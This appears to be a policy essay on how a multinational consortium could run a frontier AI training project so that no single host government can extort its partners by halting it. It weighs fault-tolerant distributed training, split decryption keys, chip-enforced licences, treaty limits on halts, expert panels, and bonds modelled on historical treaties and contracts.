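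The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended in July 2025 that the United States continue to develop secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, provided that safeguards prevent either country from overtaking it in computing power (CNAS 2025). The preliminary deal of 2025 partly met this condition by reserving four fifths of the chips for American companies. The July rule has no such quota, so the safeguard now depends on whom the Commerce Department keeps on its list.

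Carnegie Endowment (2026) also favours building abroad, but with other democracies, and proposes that they fast-track approval of one another's infrastructure investments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies, so the proposal does little to support Stargate UAE. Shared democratic values would not rule out a halt, as Germany's partners in the Eurofighter found. A democratic host might be less likely to seize the chips, but its voters could more easily force it to stop a run.

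Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that the UAE has been a great partner against Iran but doubts that this proves it can keep a data centre secure. The same doubt applies even if American companies train their models at home and use the Gulf sites only to answer users' questions, because those sites would still hold the models' weights.

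## Designs that make one host's halt less damaging

A consortium of governments has to put its chips on some member's soil, so it can't avoid hosts the way American companies can avoid the Emirati government by training at home. But it can arrange the run so that the partners lose little when one host stops its site. It can use a training method that tolerates missing sites, keep spare chips and checkpoints in several countries, and require several governments to act together before anything stops.

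### Training that continues without one site

Conventional training is easy to stall because the chips combine their adjustments after every step. In an alternative called DiLoCo, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights, apply the result to the shared model and start the next round from there. *PowerScale* (2026) explains that this kind of training copes with slow connections and unsteady power because the sites work independently between exchanges. But DiLoCo sites still wait for one another at each exchange, so one halted site would hold up the rest.

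*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google removed the wait for every site to report. A central program, the syncer, collects the sites' changes and updates the shared model as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported. It gives slower sites a short grace period if there is time to spare. It leaves a missing site out of the average, and that site can copy the current model from another site when it returns.

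The minimum number of reports the syncer needs affects how much power each host has over the run. If M hosts have one site each and the syncer needs reports from at least K of them, M − K + 1 hosts must stop together to stall the run. Any single host can therefore stall it when K equals M, and any single host can continue it alone when K is 1.

The Google team usually set the minimum at one. In a test with eight groups of chips of unequal speed, requiring all eight cut useful working time to 84 per cent. A minimum of one kept the chips busy but gave a worse model, which averaged 51.4 on text tests, compared with 54.4 when all eight were required. Adding the grace period raised the score to 55.3, so the partners could get a good model without giving every host a veto.

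Douillard and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Models trained under the two systems scored almost the same on text, 69.8 and 69.7. In tests without the simulated failures, the new method matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

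These failures were random and the chips soon came back, whereas a government that halts a run takes away a whole site, perhaps for months. The team's closest test to this started with four groups of chips and at times added up to twelve more, to simulate borrowing computers that were free at night. Adding and removing these groups had no clear effect on quality, but the original four stayed in the run throughout.

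The method also works over ordinary long-distance connections. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. But one company controlled that run, and frontier models are probably far larger.

A more independent test had a less encouraging result. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers with different hardware and job queues. Sites dropped out four times. The system had to reassign 1.2 per cent of the blocks of training data it had handed out, but lost none and trained on none twice. Communication between the sites added only 6 per cent overhead to the run. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained in a single place. The gap reflects the whole method, and the paper does not isolate the effect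 of sites dropping out.

Two other small tests examined what happens just after a loss. *FailBench* (2026) shut down one of eight workers that were exchanging updates directly, without a syncer. For about the next 16 minutes, the remaining seven learned about as fast as eight did in undisturbed runs. *Agora* (2026) tested training over the internet and found that losing machines disturbed the averaging of updates only briefly. Together these papers make it likely that a shared run could continue after losing a small site, but none tests the permanent loss of a site while training a frontier model.

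The damage from losing a site depends mainly on the site's size. If a fraction *s* of the chips leaves and the rest do all the remaining work, a run with D days left needs D/(1 − *s*) days. In Forethought's proposal, losing one ally's 6 per cent of the equipment would delay a run with 100 days left by about a week. If the United States withdrew its half, the delay would be 100 days. This kind of training would therefore remove most of an ally's leverage but leave the United States with a great deal.

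The syncer is the weak point because it holds the master copy of the model. A government with the only syncer on its territory could halt training for all the partners. The partners could afford a standby in another country, since a syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs much less computing power than a training site.

### Spare chips and checkpoints

Partners who want to continue at full speed after one host halts need spare chips in other states. With *n* hosts running equal sites, the partners must buy *n*/(*n* − 1) times the equipment the run needs so that the remaining sites can do all the work. That means buying double with two hosts, a third more with four, and an eighth more with nine.

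In the earlier example with $40 billion of equipment, enough spare chips to replace one ally's 6 per cent would cost about $2.5 billion. Leaving them idle would be wasteful, because an ally that could stop only its own site could demand perhaps tens of millions of dollars for a month. It would be better to use the chips to answer users' questions and move them to training when a host halts, although users would get worse service in the meantime. The Google experiment with borrowed chips supports this plan. Doubling the number of groups for half of the work cut training time by 25 per cent, the maximum possible, while conventional training became slightly slower.

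Protecting the run against an American halt would require another $20 billion of chips outside the United States. If the allies could afford those chips, they would need the United States less.

Checkpoints are much cheaper to duplicate than chips. If every site holds a working copy of the model, the partners lose only the recent work that the halted site had not yet sent. They would still want checkpoints in case a fault spread to all the working copies. With checkpoints in three countries, they could recover the model even if two of the governments refused to hand theirs over.

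### Keys that several governments must use together

The partners can encrypt those checkpoints and divide the key among *n* governments so that any *t* of them can unlock the checkpoints. A common method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, represents the key as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so the designers choose a random curve through that height that takes exactly *t* points to determine, and give each government a different point on it. Governments with fewer than *t* points between them learn nothing about the key.

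If *t* of *n* governments must agree, a decision can pass without *n* − *t* of them, so it takes *n* − *t* + 1 to block it. With nine governments, any one can block if all must agree, and it takes four if six must agree, as in Forethought's proposal.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election shows the danger of requiring every party to take part. The association split the election key among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result. One trustee accidentally lost his part, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then switched to a system that needs only two of the three, as Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports. A government that wanted to block a training project could claim the same accident,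 and its partners would find it hard to disprove.

A higher blocking number, meaning that more hosts must object to halt the run, makes extortion harder but also makes honest objections less likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose each of nine hosts independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to misuse a veto, and each has a 20 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model in time.

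| Hosts needed to block | Key parts needed to unlock | Chance of misuse | Chance of a justified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 37% | 87% |
| 2 | 8 | 7% | 56% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.8% | 26% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.06% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 2% |

The first row follows from the chance that none of the nine misuses its veto, which is 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63 per cent. The same figures apply to a kill switch that several hosts must use together.

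The chance of misuse in the table's fourth row is tiny only if the hosts decide separately. If four of them belong to an alliance that always acts as one, and the alliance has a 5 per cent chance of misusing its power, the overall chance rises to 5 per cent, about 80 times the figure in the table. An alliance of three, with the same 5 per cent chance, would need one more host. If each of the six others has a separate 5 per cent chance of joining in, the overall chance of misuse is about 1.3 per cent. The true chance would probably be higher, since the three could offer a fourth host part of the ransom.

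Forethought's eight allied founders fall into two groups, the intelligence partners and the semiconductor countries. Each group has four members, exactly the number needed to block decryption. The groups are not very disciplined blocs, but a dispute over chip exports could easily give the semiconductor countries a common grievance.

Split keys also cannot interrupt a run in progress, because the chips must have the weights in usable form while they train. They matter when operators reload a checkpoint or someone wants to use the finished model. The partners might want three governments to be enough to authorise a restart but require six to release the model. But anyone who can decrypt a checkpoint for a restart can also copy it, unless the chips prevent this.

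### Chips that enforce rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The processor could encrypt weights so that only certain other chips could read them, and block work that broke an agreed rule.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish rules from discretionary power. A rule binds every user equally. For example, all chips might stop any training run above a certain size unless the model has passed a safety test. Discretionary power lets an authority restrict particular devices, up to shutting down all of one user's chips.

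One form of discretionary power is control over operating licences, signed digital files that chips need to work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a licence sets how much computing its holder may do. The chip measures its own use and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. A licence can also expire on a set date, so an authority can switch off a chip by not renewing it. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. In a shared run, the licensing government would have a new chance to make demands at every expiry, much as Hungary did at each six-monthly renewal of sanctions.

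Rules that expire can create the same problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small group of major states should all have to sign each update to the rules. Each update would last about three months, after which the chips would lock. A state that refused to sign could then extract "excessive concessions" from the others. Their remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules when the states can't agree on new ones.

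| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | Room for extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that never expire | Nobody, if the user keeps the rules | Little |
| Rules that expire unless every state signs an update | Any one state | Great |
| The same, but a majority can extend the old rules | Five of nine states | A coalition could still make demands |
| Licences that any one of nine states can issue | All nine together | Little |
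| Licences that only one state can issue | That state, against any user it chooses | Greatest |

Nobody could correct a mistake in the fixed rules or adapt them to new kinds of AI, although they look safest. Letting a single state extend the old rules would also be risky, because a state that had agreed to stricter rules could secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones. If only three states have signing rights and two must approve an extension, any two can make demands of the third by threatening to withhold approval.

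A rule that formally treats every country alike can still be aimed at one of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules.

They also suggest ways to stop governments from abusing these powers, including limiting the system to serious threats to international security, writing protections into national law, and keeping the hardware out of personal devices. These are sensible protections for ordinary users but would do little for partners in a shared run, since a host could easily describe its demand as a matter of international security. It would help more if the chips accepted a licence from any one of several major states, because a user's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused.

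Aarne and Petrie's other safeguard is a baseline of permitted computing that would continue after a licence or set of rules expired. It could cover small groups of chips and models that the states had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute between governments. A frontier training run would get no protection, because the baseline would exclude that kind of work.

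Aarne and Petrie do not regard all of this leverage as abuse. They suggest that a mutual veto could help countries that are behind in AI persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They even consider leaving every approving state with a veto over the whole industry, reasoning that AI may threaten everyone. This is reasonable for someone who worries more about one country's dominance than about delay, but it means accepting the bargaining that the other safeguards are meant to prevent.

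Rules enforced by the chips could limit what a host government does by remote command or with stolen weights. They would not stop it from cutting off the electricity, so the partners would still need sites elsewhere.

The hardware is also years away. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, but those locks only have to withstand tampering by commercial customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed-processor idea in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip measurement of computation, which includes the sealed-processor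 design, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If work began now, that would happen between about 2032 and 2034.

Hardware that reveals tampering may be a quicker but weaker option. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the trade-off between security and speed of deployment, and Ansari argues that treaties need hardware that shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, more than hardware that nobody can break. Detecting tampering might be enough among allies who inspect one another's sites, but it would be less reassuring if the host itself were the suspect.

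### The cost to safety

The syncer leaves out a missing site whatever the host's reasons, so a training run that can continue after a host halts its site for extortion can also continue after a host halts in good faith. If the syncer needs only one site to continue, all eight allies in Forethought's proposal could stop their sites because they thought the model was dangerous, and the United States could still finish training it at half speed.

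*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that training could become so dispersed that governments would have no obvious point at which to intervene. A consortium with nine known sites would be far less dispersed, and its members could still stop the run together. The syncer would make this easier by giving them one place to carry out a joint decision, which the direct exchanges in *FailBench* lack. The treaty could set the syncer's minimum at six of nine sites, so that the shared run would stall if four hosts withdrew. This would protect the allies only if the United States could not change the setting alone.

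If a halt requires several hosts to agree, a host with an honest objection can still succeed by convincing enough of the others. Suppose one host has found a danger and needs three of the other eight to join it. If its evidence has a 50 per cent chance of persuading each of them, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time. If the evidence is secret and the chance is only 10 per cent, it succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie note that other countries might dismiss an unverified report of a misbehaving model as a trick to make them too cautious. Chips that kept trustworthy records could make evidence easier to share.

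The partners could also agree in advance on what should stop a run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could test a model at regular intervals and end its training if it exceeded a set level of capability. Because the chips would apply this rule automatically, hosts couldn't use it to demand money and wouldn't need the courage to invoke it. But the chips would catch only dangers that the tests could measure, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to design tests that a developer can't train a model to fail on purpose.

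Extra copies of the model also increase the risk of theft. If each host has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights or letting someone else steal them, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent with three copies in different countries and 17 per cent with nine. The partners could limit the number of saved checkpoints and encrypt them, but every site that trains in the way Google describes needs a full working copy.

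The states sharing a run could divide the model among their sites, so that no host had all of it. But then the loss of any site would remove part of the model and stop the run. If each part were kept at two sites, the run could survive the loss of any one site, but the sites would still have to exchange intermediate results constantly over long distances. *PowerScale* favors full copies where power is unreliable, because each site can then work on its own.

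The choice matters most for the American half of the equipment. Forethought's split weights would offer little protection if a full working copy of the model were kept on American soil alongside half of the project's chips. The United States would then have most of what it needed to leave the project and take the model. The allies would be much less able to extort one another, but they would also have weakened their main protection against an American seizure.

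## Rules that limit or price the right to halt

Spare capacity and split keys reduce what a host can gain by stopping its site, but they do not determine when it is allowed to stop. The project's treaty could allow halts only for certain reasons or for a limited time, and let outsiders judge whether a host's reason is good enough. It could instead give hosts a broad right to halt and charge them for using it.

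### Rights that need consent and rights with a price

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished two ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy the right by paying a price set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. Both rules can apply to the same house. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, but the government can take the house for public use and pay what it judges the house to be worth.

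Their main example is a town that wants a park on land divided into 1,000 parcels. The 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each, so the park is worth $10 million to them. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. A sale would benefit everyone, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more of the $2 million difference. If enough of them do, their demands exceed $10 million and the town gets no park. If a public body sets the price, owners can no longer hold out, but the price may be wrong. An owner who says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be telling the truth, even if his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000.

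Applied to a training run, the distinction gives four possible rules.

| Who has the right | How the other side can override it | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Host may stop the run | Partners buy its consent to a restart | The host, by bargaining |
| Host may stop the run | Partners pay a fixed sum and restart | The treaty or a panel |
| Partners may continue the run | Host buys their consent to a halt | The partners, by bargaining |
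| Partners may continue the run | Host pays a fixed sum and halts | The treaty or a panel |

A kill switch with no further rules puts the project in the top row. If several founders must all agree to a restart, each can hold out like the parcel owners. The rule in the second row would end the holdouts, but it would also let the partners pay to ignore a correct warning. The rule in the bottom row is safer in that respect, because a host that is worried enough can always stop the run.

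Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienable rights, which the holder may not sell. One reason to forbid a sale is harm to other people. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to organise a counter-offer. People outside a training project are in a similar position if a host finds a real danger and accepts money to keep quiet. The treaty could therefore forbid a host from accepting anything in return for a restart except changes that make the model safer.

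I would want that rule in any such treaty, but enforcing it would be as hard as proving whether the EU's €10.2 billion bought Orbán's consent to Ukraine's accession talks.

### Limits on reasons and time

The treaty could list the dangers that justify a halt, such as evidence that the model deceives its operators or could help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes similar limits on the government of the country where an AI company is based. In its American version, the United States could stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety and security standards. But the company would use legal devices to make expropriation as difficult and costly as possible.

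France and Germany already limit their vetoes over joint arms exports to certain grounds, but those grounds are broad enough to cover many refusals. A treaty that allowed halts only for a narrow list of dangers would leave out any that nobody foresaw when the governments signed it.

A list is also little use against a host that was going to cite safety anyway, because the host can choose a danger from the list. It does rule out open bargaining, such as when Orbán tied a loan for Ukraine to Hungary's oil supply. If a host cites a danger and then asks for money, its partners can at least point to a clear breach.

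A time limit does more to reduce the host's leverage. For example, one host could stop the run for seven days, after which the run would resume unless three of the other eight hosts voted to extend the halt. In the earlier $40 billion example, a host could demand about $77 million if it could stop the run for only seven days, compared with $329 million for 30 days. Intelsat's interim agreements had a weaker rule, which lowered the number of votes needed for some decisions after 60 days.

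The host could get around the limit by reporting a new danger every week. To prevent this, the treaty could allow each host one halt per run on its own authority and require its partners' support for any more. That would be harsh on a host whose first alarm was false and whose second was real, but by then it would have had a chance to show its partners how it tests the model.

Seven days may also be too short to check a worrying test result. The members have to decide which mistake they would rather risk when they cannot agree. Restarting too early could produce a dangerous model, while staying stopped wastes $27.4 million a day in the example. If the possible harm is very large, it makes sense to allow a longer halt, even though this gives the host some extra leverage.

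### Expert panels and deadlock clauses

Companies that sign long contracts often agree in advance on how to resolve disputes they cannot foresee. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, quotes a deadlock clause from a 32-year agreement under which the Northwest Trading Company supplied coal to the Nevada Power Company. A party that thought the terms had become unfair had to submit a written claim with supporting data. The two sides then had 60 days to agree before the matter went to arbitration. The contract counted a base price more than 10 per cent away from the market price as a hardship, which gave the arbitrator a definite standard to apply.

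A training treaty could use similar language for test results, so that a score above an agreed level would count as a danger unless the operators showed otherwise. Forethought's draft treaty already provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI. Judging a halt would be harder, because experts would have to decide quickly on evidence that might be secret or disputed.

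The partners also need a rule for what happens while the panel decides. If the run stays stopped, a slow panel adds to the host's leverage. If the run continues, the harm may occur before the panel decides. A pause of up to ten days, during which the host must show its evidence to a few cleared experts, would limit the host's demand to about $110 million in the earlier example. But a panel can meet that deadline only if the partners have appointed it and agreed on its procedures before anyone halts the run.

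### Article 7 of the Energy Charter Treaty

Article 7(5) of the *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994), which came into force in 1998, requires members to secure established energy flows to, from and between other members' territories. Under Article 7(6), reproduced in Stănescu's *Article 7*, a transit state in a dispute arising from the transit itself may not interrupt or reduce the existing flow, or allow a company it controls to do so, until the dispute procedures have finished. The only exceptions are interruptions specifically permitted by a contract governing the transit or allowed by a conciliator.

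Under the voluntary conciliation procedure in Article 7(7), a conciliator tries to bring the parties to an agreement and can set binding terms for them to observe in the meantime. A transit state can therefore still claim a higher fee, but it must keep the pipe open while it pursues the claim.

The Energy Charter's transit rules did not keep gas flowing through Ukraine in January 2009. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Statements of the Secretary General on the Russia-Ukraine gas dispute* (2009) include an early reminder that members had to secure transit flows and an offer to support a conciliator. On 9 January, two days after transit through Ukraine had stopped completely, the secretary general, André Mernier, invited the parties to begin conciliation led by George Verberg, a former head of the Dutch gas company Gasunie. Transit had still not resumed by 14 January.

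Verberg warned that a restart would probably take several days even if everyone cooperated, because the control centres along the route would have to coordinate every major step. He wanted the parties to set aside their other disputes until the gas was moving, but it stayed off until they had signed their new contracts. Pirani and colleagues concluded that neither the European Union nor the treaty had been decisive in ending the crisis.

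One reason is that Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Gazprom consistently refused to use the conciliation procedure. According to *A New Energy Charter* (2010), Gazprom wanted reliable transit through Belarus and Ukraine but also a monopoly over transit of gas from Central Asia, which it already held and wanted to preserve. It stood to gain if strict duties applied to other transit states, but would lose if they also applied to Russia. Members of a training project would have similarly mixed interests, because most would host sites themselves and also be partners in sites abroad.

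Article 7 did not fit the dispute well either. The ban in Article 7(6) applies to disputes arising from transit, but Russia and Ukraine were arguing largely about debts and the price of gas for Ukraine's own use. The broader duty in Article 7(5) still applied to Ukraine, but Ukraine could reply that Gazprom had stopped pumping. Governments had been negotiating a Transit Protocol for about nine years but had still not adopted it. The draft would have required them to restore interrupted flows quickly.

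Vladimir Chizhov, Russia's ambassador to the EU, said in February 2009 that the Energy Charter did not work properly. He wanted the EU to amend it or replace it with something more binding on transit countries such as Ukraine, according to Agence Europe's *Energy Charter has demonstrated its uselessness, Moscow says* (2009). His complaint was fair but odd, because Russia had declined to ratify the treaty.

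Russia had not ratified the treaty, so the crisis was a poor test of how Article 7 would work among states that had all accepted it. The crisis is also no evidence of how many smaller interruptions the treaty prevented. A training treaty could avoid some of these problems by requiring each country to ratify it before receiving any equipment. It should also bind the partners, who could stop a site by withholding software or staff and then blame the host.

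An agreement on a shared training run should also avoid the charter's slow start to conciliation. Under the *Rules Concerning the Conduct of the Conciliation of Transit Disputes*, the secretary general, as part of appointing a conciliator, notifies every member of a referral and asks which of them consider themselves concerned. That is reasonable in a dispute over transit fees, but it would take days while a training run stood idle.

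### Compensation and buy-outs

Under a compensation rule, the host may stop the run for any reason if it pays its partners what they lose, so no one has to judge its motives. In the $40 billion example, the partners lose $24.7 million a day, or about $740 million over 30 days. If they are sure of being compensated, a halt costs them nothing and they have no reason to pay the host to avoid one.

Courts use a similar rule for accidents. Calabresi and Melamed explain that drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure, so courts value the injury afterwards and make the person responsible pay. A halt would be difficult to value. Accountants could agree on the cost of idle chips, but the partners would also claim for the lead they had lost, and the host would call that claim inflated. The host can still demand something for not halting if the price is set too low, while an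 honest host may keep quiet about a danger if it is set too high.

Even if the price is accurate, honest and dishonest hosts pay the same to halt. The partners could excuse a host from paying if a panel upheld its reason, but they would then depend on the panel's judgement again.

Companies in a joint venture sometimes end a deadlock by having one partner buy the other out. Under a "shotgun" clause, one partner names a price per share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This encourages the first partner to name a fair price, because it doesn't know whether it will be the buyer or the seller.

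The clause works badly when one partner is much richer. Suppose a training project is worth $40 billion and the United States names a price that values it at $30 billion. An ally with 1.9 per cent of the equity would have to sell a stake worth $750 million for about $563 million, or find more than $29 billion to buy everyone else's. An independent valuation would be fairer, but buying the host's shares would not remove the host's jurisdiction over the site.

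A more useful deadlock clause would let the partners continue without the host. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams, the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project. After Hungary withdrew, Czechoslovakia decided to operate a substitute scheme on its own, and Slovakia later defended this before the International Court of Justice as the closest available approximation to the treaty. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) recounts that the court rejected this argument because, even if a principle of "approximate application" existed, it could operate only within the limits of the treaty, and the substitute scheme went beyond them. Partners who plan to move a run to other sites after a halt should therefore write the right to do so into the treaty.

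### Hostages that make a promise credible

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) uses "hostage" to mean something valuable that one party puts at risk to support its promise. In his hostage model, which he developed further in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, a buyer places an order, and the supplier can invest in special equipment to fill it. The buyer may cancel before delivery, leaving the supplier with equipment it cannot use elsewhere.

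In an invented example, the equipment costs $10 per unit ordered, and making the unit costs another $30. The buyer learns what the unit is worth to it only after the supplier has bought the equipment, and any value from zero to $100 is equally likely.

- Without a hostage, the supplier must charge $50 to break even. The buyer cancels half the time, whenever the unit turns out to be worth less than the price. Its average gain is $12.50.
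- If the buyer posts a $10 hostage that it loses by cancelling, the supplier can charge $40. The buyer now accepts any unit worth more than $30 and cancels only 30 per cent of the time. Its average gain, after the lost hostages, is $14.50.

The supplier breaks even in both cases, so the buyer, who posted the hostage, gets the whole benefit. A host might volunteer a bond for the same reason. If its partners trusted it not to halt without good cause, they might put more equipment on its territory or accept a larger share of the costs. The host has the most reason to offer a bond before construction starts, while its partners can still choose another country.

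Williamson points out that money, though it looks like the ideal hostage, tempts whoever stands to receive it. A supplier who would gain from a cancellation may withhold information or do the bare minimum until the buyer cancels. Partners in a training run could likewise hide reassuring test results from a nervous host, wait for it to halt and then claim its bond.

Williamson's answer is the "ugly princess". A king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should choose the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A training project could achieve much the same by giving forfeited bonds to a fund for safety research. The halting state's partners would then gain nothing by provoking a halt, but they would also receive no compensation for the time they lost.

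A hostage can also be worth less to the person who gave it than the other side believes. Friedman recalls in *The Hostage Problem* that King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as security for an agreement. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had "the hammer and anvil" to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

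According to a critical note on Williamson's article, a hostage matters only if its holder would carry out the threat when the time came. Partners who need the host's electricity next year might be as reluctant to do so as Stephen was. They could instead deposit the bond with a bank that must pay it out when a panel rules against the host, so that no partner has to decide whether to enforce the penalty.

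### How large a bond would have to be

Suppose a host could gain $329 million, the sum from the earlier 30-day example, by halting the run on a pretext, and would keep the money whatever a panel later found. The host loses its bond if the panel rejects its reason for halting. The panel upholds 80 per cent of honest halts and 20 per cent of pretextual ones.

A host that halts on a pretext therefore loses its bond 80 per cent of the time. Its average loss exceeds its gain of $329 million only if the bond is larger than $329 million divided by 0.8, or about $411 million. An honest host would lose the same bond 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of about $82 million.

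Whether the honest host still halts the run depends on what the halt is worth to it. If the halt is worth $100 million after the host's own losses, the host will accept an average cost of up to that much and so risk a bond of up to $500 million. Any bond between $411 million and $500 million would then deter the pretextual host but not the honest one. The table shows how this range changes with the panel's accuracy.

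| Honest halts upheld | Pretexts upheld | Smallest bond that deters a pretext | Average cost of that bond to an honest host | Largest bond the honest host would risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $366 million | $37 million | $1 billion |
| 80% | 20% | $411 million | $82 million | $500 million |
| 70% | 30% | $470 million | $141 million | $333 million |
| 50% | 50% | $658 million | $329 million | $200 million |
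| 95% | 50% | $658 million | $33 million | $2 billion |

With the 70 per cent panel, no bond works for this host, because any bond large enough to deter a halt on a pretext would also deter an honest one. A host that valued the honest halt at more than $141 million would still halt the run, so the same panel could be reliable enough for a grave danger but not for a doubtful one.

If the panel upholds a fraction *h* of honest halts and *q* of pretextual ones, and an honest halt is worth V to the host, the bond must be more than $329 million/(1 − *q*) but less than V/(1 − *h*) to deter only the pretextual ones. When *h* and *q* are equal, the panel cannot tell the two apart. Any bond that deters pretextual halts then costs an honest host at least $329 million on average, so it also deters any honest halt worth less than that to the host.

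The last row is the most encouraging. Its panel believes half of all pretexts but rarely disbelieves an honest host, so the bond costs an honest host only $33 million on average. A lenient panel with a large bond can do better than a stricter panel with a smaller bond, which suggests giving the host the benefit of the doubt.

These percentages are invented, and real hosts would try to change them. A government planning a pretext would wait for an ambiguous test result and copy the kind of evidence that had persuaded the panel before. An honest government with secret intelligence might have to present a weaker case than it had. Both problems would make the panel less accurate than it had been in practice cases.

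The bond could be much smaller if the panel could also make the host give back what it had won. The host would then keep the $329 million only in the 20 per cent of cases in which the panel believed it, and a bond of about $82 million would be enough. The average cost to an honest host would fall to $16 million. But if the host had won a copy of the weights instead of money, the panel could not reverse that gain once the host had made more copies.

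A quick decision also helps. If the panel rules within ten days, the host can demand only $110 million, so the bond falls to about $137 million and its average cost to an honest host falls to $27 million.

### Whether a price would silence honest warnings

The safety case against bonds is stronger than the table suggests, because a host bears only part of the harm it might prevent. Suppose a host believes that continuing the run has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, a tenth of it on the host's own territory. The expected loss is $500 million in total, but only $50 million for the host. If the bond costs an honest host $82 million on average, a host that considers only its own interests will not call a halt.

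The project could correct this by rewarding hosts whose halts the panel upholds. With the 80 per cent panel, a bond of $440 million and a reward of $110 million, an honest host would break even on average, because its expected reward and its expected loss would both be $88 million. A pretextual host would expect to win $22 million from the reward and lose $352 million of its bond, and this net loss of $330 million would exceed its $329 million gain. A host also could not make money by halting at random in the hope of a reward.

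But a reward doesn't help if the panel upholds honest and pretextual halts equally often, because any reward that covers an honest host's losses also covers a dishonest host's.

A minister might also worry more about the humiliation of losing $440 million than about the average over many cases. The members could reduce this risk by requiring a bond only for a halt that a host orders alone. A host could then show the others its evidence and ask them to vote for a halt without risking a bond. If the danger were too urgent to wait for a vote, the host would probably value the halt at far more than $82 million.

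### Whether rich states would simply pay

A rich government that wants only money has no reason to use the pretext, even though $411 million is a small sum to it, because it could win only $329 million. The bond fails when the host wants something worth more than the treaty's drafters assumed.

In the earlier example, an outside rival might pay slightly more than $822 million for a 30-day halt. Deterring a host from accepting this would take a bond of over $1 billion. No plausible bond would be large enough to deter a halt that decided which country led in AI, or an American seizure of the project. A bond can restrain a host that wants money, but the partners still need other protection against a determined rival.

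Poorer members might struggle to post the bond in cash. An ally that had invested $750 million in the $40 billion of equipment would have to deposit another $411 million, and its partners could accuse it of bad faith if it fell short. The ally could instead pledge its shares in the project, which would be worth enough to cover the bond.

Setting bonds in proportion to wealth would spread the burden more fairly but could make them less effective. A small host with a kill switch for the whole project can do as much damage as a large one, so a bond based on its national income might be far too small to deter it.

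### Whether a treaty can restrain a sovereign

A host government can cut the power even if it has agreed not to, and no court can physically restore it. Penalties that depend on the government's later cooperation, such as a promise to pay compensation, may therefore be worth little. A bond already held abroad can be collected without that cooperation.

Iran provided this kind of security under the Algiers Declarations of 1981, which ended the crisis over the American hostages in Tehran. The United States released billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and $1 billion went into a Security Account at a Dutch bank, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. The money could be used only to pay claims against Iran, mostly by Americans, that an international tribunal had upheld. Iran's central bank waived its immunity in disputes over the agreement that governed the account, and Iran had to top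 up the account whenever its balance fell below $500 million.

Iran replenished the account for years, but stopped after some large awards brought the balance down to about $254 million on 5 November 1992. It argued that the money left was enough for the remaining claims. The United States complained in 1993, and in December 2000 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled that Iran had been violating its obligation since 1992. But the tribunal declined to order Iran to pay, saying it expected both governments to comply. The United States was not satisfied, and the tribunal held a hearing in another case about the account in September 2003.

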